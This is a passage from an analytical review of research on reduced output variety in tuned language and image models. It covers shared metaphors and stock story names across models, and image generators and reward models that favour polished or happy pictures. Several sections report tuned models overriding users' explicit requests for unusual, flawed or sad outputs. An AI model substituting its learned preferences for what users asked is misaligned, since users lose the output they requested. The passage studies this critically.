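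But raters would seldom dislike a format rule. None of the 15 tasks requires a deliberately dull story or an answer that most people would find unpleasant. The Olmo 3 comparison shows the stages at which variety falls, but not whether a tuned model overrides unusual requests. Testing that would require giving every checkpoint the same unusual requests and scoring whether each one complied.

Shypula, Li and colleagues allowed for quality in another way in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), by counting only good outputs. As Karouzos and colleagues summarize the result, preference-tuned models retain more variety among their high-quality outputs. This seems to contradict the narrowing among right answers in Olmo 3, but both can be true if the studies count differently. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories, of which only three are good, each of a different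 kind, while a tuned model writes 16 good stories of five kinds. The tuned model has produced more kinds of good story, although the base model's good stories differ more from one another.

In that example, a writer who generates 16 drafts and keeps the best is better off with the tuned model. Across many users, though, the base model may be better. If the pattern held for a thousand people, the base model would produce nearly 200 good stories, possibly all different, while the tuned model might still produce only a few kinds of story.

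### People as the standard of comparison

A base model may not have the right amount of variety, so *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people instead. For each question, the researchers estimated how often two independent answers match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people.

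The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma family and two from the Qwen family, on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one answer. Three of the models were much too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. The researchers also compared the structure of Python programs on programming problems. There, both Gemma models were too uniform, but both Qwen models were too varied, with a ratio as low as 0.74.

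After further fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human survey answers, every model stayed within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on human programs also moved all four models closer to the human level. Very small training sets could make the match worse. The model that started near the human level rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

Some of the excess variety in the Qwen models' code may come from programs that failed to solve the problem. The human programs were all accepted solutions, but a model's program only had to be valid Python to count. The surveys don't have this weakness, but no model's survey answers were clearly too varied before tuning.

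The paper also proves that the difference between the two match rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that has learned its examples well must be about as varied as they are. This helps explain why SFT had opposite effects in different studies. Thousands of survey respondents disagree with one another, so a model that imitates them should give varied answers, but one that imitates two related language models may not. The experiments don't show what preference tuning does, because the researchers started with models that had already been through assistant training.

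### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A tuned model that keeps giving the same answer may still contain information about the alternatives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to output A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent. It output A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. But when they asked the model to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave the right proportions.

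In another test, GPT-4o was told to choose the first or last of five options with equal probability and never the middle three. It never chose the middle three, but it chose the first option every time. Each output was acceptable by itself, so the failure was visible only across many calls.

Raising the temperature could not fix this. On some targets, the model's preference for one answer was so strong that a 70–30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2. Forbidding the common answer didn't work either. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent.

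Jang and colleagues tested whether tuning was responsible by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models on five target distributions. They measured total variation distance, which is 0 when the outputs match the target and 1 when they don't overlap with it. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5. Mistral's public description includes SFT but not RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

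In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. SFT and DPO contributed about equally, unlike in the Olmo 3 story results. More training doesn't always increase the error. A version of Qwen 2.5 with much more training on code, but no instruction tuning, did slightly better than its base model.

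Jang and colleagues also added varying amounts of the weight changes from tuning to the base model, keeping the prompt fixed. The more of the change they added, the further the outputs moved from the target. Extending the change 25 percent beyond the released OLMo 2 SFT model raised the error from 0.32 to 0.41. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two models, because only the weights differed.

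The title's "cannot" is too strong. The tuned Llama model came closer to a 70–30 split than its base model did, and all three base models missed two of the five targets by a wide margin. The contrast with describing is also less impressive than it looks, because the prompt stated the distribution and the model could repeat it.

A test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys avoids this problem because the prompt didn't contain the results. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different invented respondents, and the average distance between the combined answers and the real results was 0.46. When they asked the model directly for the distribution of opinion, the distance fell to 0.22. Tuned models may therefore retain a fair amount of information about how people's answers vary, even when their own answers hardly vary.

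### Elias and the lighthouse

Stock names in fiction are an example of the same concentration. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. When models had no special instructions about names, each model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in every language. Leo is a popular name in France, but it made up 16.6 percent of the characters in the French stories and only 0.7 percent of recorded births.

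Banning each model's 20 most common names worked somewhat better than banning 42. The top name's share fell to 8 percent, but new names, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories, partly took the place of the banned ones. The models also invented more names. In the English stories, the share of names found in US records fell from 52 to 20 percent.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied finished models, so their results don't show where the names come from. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the source in training data. They generated 20,000 stories with four models from different developers, using prompts as plain as "Write a story." At least one of eleven words, including Elias, Mara, Elara, keeper and clockmaker, appeared in 88 percent of the stories. More than half of the stories contained a lighthouse.

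Human writing doesn't explain how often the name Elias appears in the generated stories. Its rate there was about 2,400 per million words, compared with fewer than three per million in a collection of recent novels. It was almost as rare in the web fiction used to train Olmo 3's base model. In the stories later used for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, it appeared 53 times per million words, still far below the rate in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of those 78,958 training stories contained any of the eleven words.

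The words became more common at later stages, appearing in 3 percent of the SFT stories, 8 percent of the DPO stories and 11 percent of those used in reinforcement learning. This could mean preference tuning amplified a pattern that was rare in the SFT data. But for DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected stories contained just as many lighthouses, the pairs would not have trained the model to favour them.

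Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation. Many of the other stories were fan fiction or contained adult material, and training may have steered the model away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, leaving the harmless lighthouse keeper as one of the safer options. They leave testing this to future work.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate the finding when they describe it as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. The eleven words include "baker" and "mayor", which are more common in the novels than in the web fiction, so many of the 3,053 stories may be unrelated to the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno also didn't retrain a model without those stories, and they prompted only the finished Olmo model. The intermediate checkpoints are public, so giving each the same five prompts would show at which stage the lighthouse became common.

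## Do different models give the same answers?

Someone who gets a stock story from one model can try another, but this helps only if the second model tends to produce different stories. Models from four different developers produced the lighthouse stories, which suggests that switching may not help.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in more than 70 models. They took 26,070 open-ended queries, such as requests for slogans, stories or explanations, from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They had each model answer 100 of these queries 50 times each, then compared the embeddings of the answers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for texts with nothing in common.

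The study's detailed results cover 25 of the strongest or largest models. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Some shared whole phrases. For a query about a line of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

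In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions, the answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### One river, not two clusters

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this example first. They collected new answers about time and 11 other topics from 15 newer models. They also obtained from Jiang and colleagues the original answers of 43 open-weight models.

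A two-dimensional plot of the new answers' embeddings captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation between them. Schaeffer and colleagues then ran three clustering methods on the embeddings without reducing them to two dimensions, and found 4 to 52 clusters per topic. These counts vary too widely to be a good guide to the number of ideas, but none of the methods produced only two clusters.

In a more direct check that didn't use embeddings, Claude Fable 5 read the answers and recorded what each one compared time to. Some answers contain several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

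| Metaphor for time | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Second most common | 18.4% (sculptor) | 4.5% (thief) |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The description of two clusters was wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more varied. One metaphor dominates, and many others appear rarely. Schaeffer and colleagues stress the rare metaphors because a prompt might bring out alternatives that a model already produces occasionally. But most of the rare metaphors appeared only in answers that listed several, and those answers came mainly from five of the 15 models. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85 percent used the river.

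Time is also an extreme case, because each model's own answers were more alike on it than on any of the other 11 topics. Across all 12, though, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, so the results for the newer models closely match the original measurement.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will be far more similar than answers to different questions, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues noted that random pairs of answers have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high, but those pairs answer different questions.

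Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that answer the same query with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. To group answers by idea, they clustered the embeddings of the original answers to 50 queries and had Claude label the main idea of answers to 15 queries. The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with Claude's labels. The share of these pairs with a similarity above 0.8 was 32 percent with clustering and 20 percent with Claude's labels, so a similarity above that threshold is weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea.

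Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2 percent of same-query response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8 under min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs that express different ideas, so some of the effect remains.

The ratio is rough, however. The 61.2 percent is for answers from the same model, while the different-idea pairs came from a pool of models, so part of the gap may be due to a model's habits of phrasing. Judging by the original set-up, the 61.2 percent may also count queries with an average above 0.8, not individual pairs. Any group of writers who sometimes repeat an idea would probably produce a ratio above one, so the ratio can't be used to determine whether models repeat ideas more than people do.

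Another of the original measurements has a similar problem. For each query, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. If all the models answered alike, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 of the 25 would appear. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows how many writers would appear if the same test were run on 25 people writing independently.

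Jiang and colleagues have since toned down these claims. In their October 2026 text, they describe the random-pair figure only as a reference for the similarity scale, and what they earlier called "two primary clusters" they now call two visually prominent regions of a flat plot. They had also concluded from the failure of min-p that the remedy must come from training. The failure of one sampling method doesn't show that, and Schaeffer and colleagues could raise the variety scores just by rewording prompts. Jiang and colleagues now describe training as one part of a broader solution. They kept the similarity figures and the name "Artificial Hivemind."

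### People and web pages for comparison

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps doing so may only be reflecting what people write. Testing this requires asking people the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with crowd workers on three prompts, but they left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

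In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with answers that volunteers had written for OpenAssistant2, a public dataset for training assistants. They gave the same 390 prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 open-weight models. The average similarity was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from two different models, and 0.657 for answers from two different people. Switching models therefore lowered similarity about halfway from the same-model level to the level between people.

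Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque, which several of the models wrote badly. But most prompts had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were four times as long. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap in similarity between one model's answers and different people's answers, but Davey and colleagues didn't repeat that check for different models. It's fairly likely that different models give more similar answers than different people do, but how much more similar is less certain.

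In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted factual claims instead of measuring similarity, with web search as the baseline. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests per topic. Another model split the answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that imply each other. Their score is the effective number of distinct claims, which works like the Vendi score but doesn't count partial similarity between claims.

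Every model scored below the top 40 Google results for the same topics. The search results averaged 3,110, about 19 percent more than the highest-scoring model, GPT-5, which averaged 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web claims was less complete than the samples from the models. Giving models excerpts from web pages raised their scores. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more of the standard account.

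Forty web pages have many authors, so it would be surprising if one model matched their range of claims. The comparison is still useful because people increasingly ask a model instead of searching the web. It doesn't measure accuracy, though, and some of the extra claims on the web may be false or irrelevant.

### Alike in meaning, different in form

Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so two answers can have similar embeddings and still read very differently. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and only 0.14 with those for form. A measure that matches the answers sentence by sentence did better on meaning, at 0.61.

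Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, from sentence-level content to the use of lists and stock closing phrases. They scored each measure on a scale from 0, where different models' answers were as different as random pairs, to 1, where they were as alike as answers from the same model. Embedding similarity scored 0.91 and sentence-level content 0.81, while stock openings and closings scored 0.12 and 0.10. They conclude that different models' answers are similar in content but differ in wording.

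The contrast comes partly from the scale. Its baseline is random pairs of answers to different questions, so almost any two answers to the same question get a high score for meaning, a problem Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out. Headers and stock openings depend much less on the question, so random pairs are a tougher comparison for those features.

The raw distances avoid this problem and still support the conclusion. Two answers from the same model were 0.26 apart on the sentence-level measure, and two from different models were 0.32 apart, a small difference. The distance in header use rose from 0.08 within a model to 0.40 between models. Users who switch models will notice changes in layout and manner before they notice different ideas.

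Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Each model's answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Different models grew further apart on 14 of 21, most of all in their closing phrases and vocabulary. Among the content measures, the embedding distance between models fell by 10 percent, while the sentence-level distance rose by almost 10 percent. Whether models appear to be converging therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

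The growing repetition seems to conflict with Wright and colleagues' finding that newer models made more varied claims in every family but Qwen. However, Qiu and colleagues repeated the same prompt, while Wright and colleagues reworded the request 200 times. A model could give a fixed answer to each prompt and still respond more to changes in wording. If so, users who rephrase their questions would see more variety than those who press "regenerate".

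### Where raters disagree

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each item. Of these, 18,750 are scores from 1 to 5 for single answers, and 12,500 are choices between two answers to the same query. Most preference datasets have only a few raters per item, too few to distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half love and half dislike.

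The study compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The scores matched human ratings less well when answers were of similar average quality or when raters disagreed about them. If a reward model gives different scores to two answers that people like equally, preference tuning will push the model toward the higher-scoring one, even though people don't prefer it.

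But part of the drop comes from how the answers were selected. Correlations tend to be lower when ratings vary less, so selecting answers with similar ratings would lower the correlation even for an excellent judge. Answers that raters disagree on also tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, which lowers the correlation in much the same way. One could measure how much of the drop is due to the reward models and judges by checking how well half of the raters predict the other half's ratings on the same items.

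### Why surveys can't identify the cause

Reward models that apply a single standard of quality could make different models' answers more alike, but surveys of tuned models can't establish that they did. Without untuned versions of the same models, we don't know how similar the answers would have been before tuning. The surveys' prompts also provide little evidence about whether models override what users ask for, and Qiu and colleagues even removed instructions about style from theirs.

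Developers also train on many of the same web pages, and some train on answers from the same few older models, as the Olmo 3 team did. Two models that imitate a third will resemble each other even if no rater compared their answers. Jiang and colleagues name shared data and machine-written text as possible explanations.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave base models the start of a cheerful assistant's reply that introduces a metaphor about time, and let each model finish the sentence. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B chose a river in 87 percent of its completions, so a strong preference for one metaphor can exist before any tuning. Without the cheerful opening, its metaphors were much more varied. Recent web text includes many chatbot replies, so the opening may have steered the model toward text that tuned models wrote.

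The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 most often produced a thief, at 85 and 76 percent respectively, but thieves appeared in only 4.5 percent of answers from the 43 tuned models that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. If these base models are typical, pretraining may explain why each model has a favourite answer, and later training may explain why so many models share the same one. However, three small models and one sentence pattern are weak evidence for this.

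Qiu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from two open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The embedding distance between the models' answers was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Preference tuning evidently made their answers more similar. But the same institute built both models. If it tuned them on similar preference comparisons, they may have converged because of that data rather than because raters everywhere like the same things.

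## Image generators asked for ugly, dark or sad pictures

To test whether image generators override unusual requests, Guo and colleagues asked ten of them for pictures that most raters dislike. They also tested the reward models that developers use to tune image generators.

### Turning captions into requests for flaws

Guo and colleagues started with 300 random captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. They took descriptions of image flaws from VisionReward, a dataset in which people rate images on separate qualities such as lighting, colour and detail. Its instructions to raters describe what a bad image looks like on each quality, and the researchers used the descriptions for 12 qualities. For each caption, they drew two to four qualities at random. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model that handles both text and images, then rewrote the caption to request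 the corresponding flaws.

One prompt, based on a caption about a table set for a meal, describes an "extremely blurry and fragmented" image with warped proportions. Another describes a barely visible red bus on a dim street, in a scene that evokes loneliness and anxiety. An illustrator might well request the bus scene, but the table prompt reads more like a list of defects, and few users would write it that way. Guo and colleagues reply that clarity is the only one of the 12 qualities that could count as a technical flaw.

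Each generator made one picture from the ordinary caption and one from the unusual prompt. Qwen3-VL-235B then chose the picture that better fitted the unusual prompt. The generator succeeded if the chosen picture was the one made from that prompt, however small the margin. This kept a generator that always makes bad pictures from passing, because its ordinary picture would look just as bad. A smaller Qwen model, trained on VisionReward, also scored both pictures on the requested qualities without seeing any prompt.

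### Tuned generators and their relatives

DanceFlux, which ByteDance made by tuning the open generator Flux Dev, did worst. About 64 percent of the time, its picture for the unusual prompt showed the requested qualities no better than its ordinary picture did. Flux Dev succeeded on significantly more of the same prompts, which suggests that many of DanceFlux's failures were overrides of the user's request rather than gaps in ability.

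DanceFlux was trained mainly on two reward scores. One came from HPSv2.1, the predecessor of HPSv3, which scores images for general appeal. The other came from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions without using human ratings. DanceFlux's training therefore rewarded matching the prompt, but not enough to prevent the overrides.

The table below uses HPSv3 to measure conventional polish, scoring every picture against the ordinary caption. The first column of numbers shows the average score for ordinary pictures, inferred from the published figures. The next shows how far that score fell when the prompt asked for flaws, and the last shows the fall on the requested qualities according to the smaller Qwen judge. A larger fall means the generator went further toward what the prompt asked for.

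| Generator | Tuned toward | Polish of ordinary pictures | Fall in polish | Fall on requested qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | probably general taste | 12.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| DanceFlux | general taste, prompt match | 13.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| PrefFlux | complex prompts | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Flux Krea | one team's taste | 12.1 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| SDXL | (starting point for comparison) | 8.5 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
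| Playground 2.5 | general taste | 11.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | (starting point for comparison) | 11.7 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| The same, PickScore-tuned | general taste | 13.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| The same, GenEval-tuned | prompt following | 11.5 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Nano Banana | not public | 12.1 | 9.4 | 3.3 |

Google's Nano Banana makes ordinary pictures about as polished as Flux Dev's, but its score drops to 2.7 when the prompt asks for flaws. A generator can evidently make attractive pictures by default and still make ugly ones on request.

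Flux Krea did best in the Flux family even though its developers tuned it for looks. They tuned it to their own taste instead of an average one, which may have left it more flexible. It may also have done better because they started from a rawer version of Flux than Flux Dev, or because the tuning was fairly light, as Guo and colleagues suspect.

The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore, another reward model for general appeal, showed no significant fall in success rate (p = 0.57). However, its pictures stayed much more polished, with a fall of 2.8 points compared with 5.2 for the original model. This difference may not show up in the success rate because any margin, however small, counts as a success, so a user who asked for heavy blur and got slight softness would be recorded as satisfied.

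Playground 2.5 shows the opposite pattern. It succeeded significantly less often than SDXL, yet its scores fell slightly further on both measures. Guo and colleagues think SDXL's scores fell less because its ordinary pictures were already poor. I think this comparison is inconclusive.

Guo and colleagues also report very strong statistical results for the polish of the unusual pictures alone. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a generator tuned for looks makes every picture more polished. Its unusual pictures would score higher even if it responded to the request as strongly as the related model. The success rates and how far the scores fall are better evidence, which is strong for DanceFlux and mixed for the other two models tuned toward general taste.

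### Reward models that score the wrong picture higher

In the second half of the study, Guo and colleagues gave reward models the unusual prompt and both pictures to see which picture each model scored higher. They counted Qwen3-VL-235B's choice as the right answer and dropped ties.

| Model | Trained on human preferences? | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no | 97% |
| CLIP | no | 91% |
| PickScore | yes | 85% |
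| HPS | yes | 84% |
| ImageReward | yes | 76% |
| MPS | yes | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 57% |
| HPSv3 | yes | 38% |

Aesthetic bias in the reward models explains these results much better than a failure to understand the prompts. If the prompts were too long or strange to understand, CLIP and BLIP should have failed as well, since both are small, fairly old models. Developers built several of the reward models in the table on top of them, and HPSv3 is built on a newer, larger model, Qwen2-VL-7B. A model that could not interpret the prompts would also score near 50 percent, but HPSv3 scored 38 percent, which means it favored the wrong picture more often than the right one. For the table set for a meal, it gave the clean picture 10.4 and the blurred one 6.5, although the prompt asked for blur.

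The test is unbalanced, though. CLIP's published accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines missed and mistaken choices) imply that the flawed picture was the right answer in about 90 percent or more of the pairs. A program that always chose the flawed picture would therefore do about as well as CLIP without reading the prompt. This makes CLIP's 91 percent only modest evidence of comprehension, and a better test would include many pairs where the clean picture is the right answer. The imbalance doesn't explain HPSv3's poor result, because HPSv3 received the prompt and still mostly chose the clean picture.

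In the study, DanceFlux learned partly from HPSv2.1, which was correct 57 percent of the time, and its success rate fell sharply. The tuned Stable Diffusion learned from PickScore, which was correct 85 percent of the time, and its success rate held up. The theory of preference tuning predicts this pattern, because tuning moves a generator toward images that its reward model scores highly. But these are only two cases, and they used different training methods, so the pattern could also be a coincidence.

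### How HPSv3 learned its taste

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes screening raters and dropping pairs they disagreed on. To pass, a rater had to match the answers of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each new pair.

Ma and colleagues count high agreement among raters as a strength of the dataset, and report an average of 76.5 percent, against 59.9 percent for its predecessor. But raters agree more easily when one picture is clearly botched than when one is sharp and the other moody, so the filter probably removes many pairs that set a sharp picture against a moody one.

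The filter didn't cover all the training data. About 652,000 of the 1.5 million pairs came from the new dataset. Most of the others came from older datasets, and 150,000 were choices by Midjourney users, some of whom may have wanted strange pictures.

The instructions to raters may matter as much as the filter. They list detail, artistry and aesthetics among the criteria and include the warning "do not only consider the text and image correlation". A rater who chose a more attractive picture over a more faithful one was therefore following the instructions. Ma and colleagues name similarity to the prompt as one criterion, but raters worked quickly, averaging about six and ten seconds in the two examples with published timings.

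The photographs in the dataset were also unusually pretty. Ma and colleagues collected millions of images from the internet, scored them with an automatic aesthetic model and kept the top 10 percent in each category, 57,759 in all. Other models captioned these photographs, and image generators made competing pictures from the captions. This selection would rarely keep a photograph blurred on purpose, and captions of pretty photographs rarely describe ugly pictures. HPSv3 was therefore probably trained on few cases where the ugly picture was the right answer. Ma and colleagues say the raters, 89 percent of whom were between 18 and 40, capture "the preferences of fashion-conscious consumers".

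A user study in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* suggests that the wording of rating instructions affects how strongly people favor attractive faces. Its 47 participants ranked faces that they believed were all generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real ones, they ranked the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked only about image fidelity. The effect was stronger when they were asked for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Better instructions would therefore probably reduce the bias but not remove it.

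### Sad faces and real photographs

Emotion is a cleaner test than blur because a sad face is not a technical defect. In a conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) show one face edited to express four emotions. HPSv3 scored the happy version 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the frightened one 10.6. They then tested how often models chose the right picture when the prompt asked for a negative emotion.

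| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 chose the happy face 81 percent of the time. Anger is the clearest case because BLIP almost never got it wrong. BLIP did worse on fear than on the other two emotions, so some of the errors on fear may come from faces that are hard to read. The image generator DanceFlux also produced neutral or happy faces when prompts asked for negative emotions.

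The poster also compares DanceFlux with Flux Krea on prompts for social criticism, such as a kneeling soldier under a blood-red sky or a masked child by a polluted river. Guo and colleagues describe DanceFlux's versions as sanitized, and report that HPSv3 scored them higher in all 20 pairs. The scores add little, because DanceFlux was trained on HPSv3's predecessor and HPSv3 would probably score its pictures higher on most subjects.

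*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reports that steering generators with preference models made faces in portraits younger and more feminine, and could override prompts that explicitly asked for unattractive faces. This is useful support because it comes from different researchers and involves a different kind of request.

Guo and colleagues compared 2,928 deliberately ugly photographs with clean generated substitutes. HPSv3 scored the substitutes 5.9 points higher on average. For scale, the scores of Nano Banana's ordinary pictures have a standard deviation of about 3. Part of the gap may arise because the photographs in HPSv3's training data were selected for beauty, so ugly ones were unfamiliar. Whatever the cause, a generator tuned to score well on HPSv3 would learn to avoid the style.

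Paintings score low too. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.2 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.7, while polished generated images typically score between 10 and 15. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 artworks and found that some reward models ranked them below the output of early image generators. These results are weaker evidence that generators override users' requests, because HPSv3 was trained mainly on photographs and generated images, and a low score for a painting doesn't show what a generator will do when someone asks for one.

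### How far to trust the judges and the comparisons

Qwen3-VL-235B wrote the unusual prompts, judged which generators had followed them and supplied the correct answers for the reward models. The second judge was a smaller model from the same family. If both models interpret phrases like "chaotic composition" in the same particular way, that could affect all three steps. Guo and colleagues compared the choices with human judgments and found a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5-Chat, from another developer, agreed with Qwen on 85 percent of pairs, and would have agreed on more if its ties had not been counted as choices of the clean picture. The judging therefore seems good enough for comparing generators, since any bias in it applies to all of them. The 64 percent figure is less reliable because it would change with a stricter or looser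 judge.

The prompts may be unrealistic even when people agree with the judge. Randomly combined flaws can be hard to draw in one image, and some prompts describe what should be missing, which generators often handle badly. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) notes that base generators often fail to produce extremely dark or bright backgrounds through prompting alone. A tuned generator that fails to draw a nearly black street may have inherited that failure from its base model. Comparing it with a less tuned related model helps, because an inherited failure should appear in both.

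Flux Dev, however, had probably already been through aesthetic tuning, so the gap between it and DanceFlux may understate the total effect of preference tuning. The Playground comparison may overstate the effect, since a difference in general quality can look like a difference in how well the models follow prompts. Each generator also made only one picture per prompt, whereas a user can ask again.

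### The wine glass that won't fill

Some requests fail for reasons that have little to do with taste. In 2025, many users noticed that image generators failed to draw a wine glass filled to the brim. Pyatko (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, reports that Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, while GPT-4o came close and sometimes succeeded. Changing "completely full" to "filled to the brim" in the prompt made no difference.

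The likely cause is a shortage of training images. People photograph wine as they serve it, so the web has very few pictures of brim-full glasses. Pyatko's explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from what is common online, not from a count of images in any training set. It would also explain why rewording the prompt didn't help, since a model that could easily draw a full glass might have responded to a different phrase.

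Preference tuning fixed the problem. Pyatko had Stable Diffusion generate 12,800 pairs of pictures and asked people which picture in each pair was better, using a ranked list of criteria that included a full glass. Training on their choices gradually produced fuller glasses. When raters were asked only which picture fitted the prompt better, without the list, the model collapsed. Pyatko wrote this for Rapidata, a company that sells human ratings, so the claim that people were better judges than GPT-4o needs some caution. The experiment still shows that comparisons can teach a model to follow an unusual request if raters judge that request and know what to look for.

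This result also makes it harder to tell whether a model is overriding a request or lacks the skill to carry it out. Stable Diffusion learned from its own pictures, so some of them must already have been fuller than others. The model already had a weak form of the ability, and training strengthened it.

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly whether image models favor familiar images in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* They wrote 1,092 scenarios about science and society, each with an ordinary version and a version that changes a natural or social rule and states the visible result. Gemini-3-Pro judged the images, and every model scored lower on the altered versions. Nano Banana Pro fell from 0.93 to 0.76, GPT-Image-1.5 from 0.90 to 0.74, and the open model FLUX.2-dev from 0.83 to 0.48.

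The scoring enlarges these drops a little, because an altered picture gets zero if the model failed the ordinary version, but the gap for FLUX.2-dev is too large for that to be the main reason. Lei and colleagues also replaced the names of key objects and features with descriptions, to keep the models from drawing the picture usually associated with a name. Every open model improved. FLUX.2-dev improved most, from 0.42 to 0.51 as scored by a different judge. The gains were mostly small, so word associations explain only part of the problem. Lei and colleagues had no untuned versions to compare, so they can't rule out a contribution from preference tuning, but raters have no obvious reason to dislike a picture in which, for example, gravity pulls sideways.

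### Newer generators

Most of the generators that Guo and colleagues tested are now old, and there is little evidence on their successors. OpenRouter's *All benchmarks*, a page comparing models, still includes the full wine glass as a test of whether a model follows the prompt or its training data. Its prompt explicitly asks for wine level with the rim. In *Follow Up*, an informal post about Nano Banana 2, a user describes asking only for a "full glass of wine" and getting what a restaurant would call full. That is a sensible default for an ambiguous request and doesn't show the model overriding the user's intent.

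GPT-Image-2, a 2026 model, can draw an unattractive face. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* shows one that the model made from a blurred portrait and a prompt asking for unattractiveness. Four reward models scored it below an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, despite visible errors in the older picture. One example is little evidence of how often GPT-Image-2 complies, but it shows that a generator can follow such a prompt even when the reward models people might use to judge or tune it prefer an attractive face.

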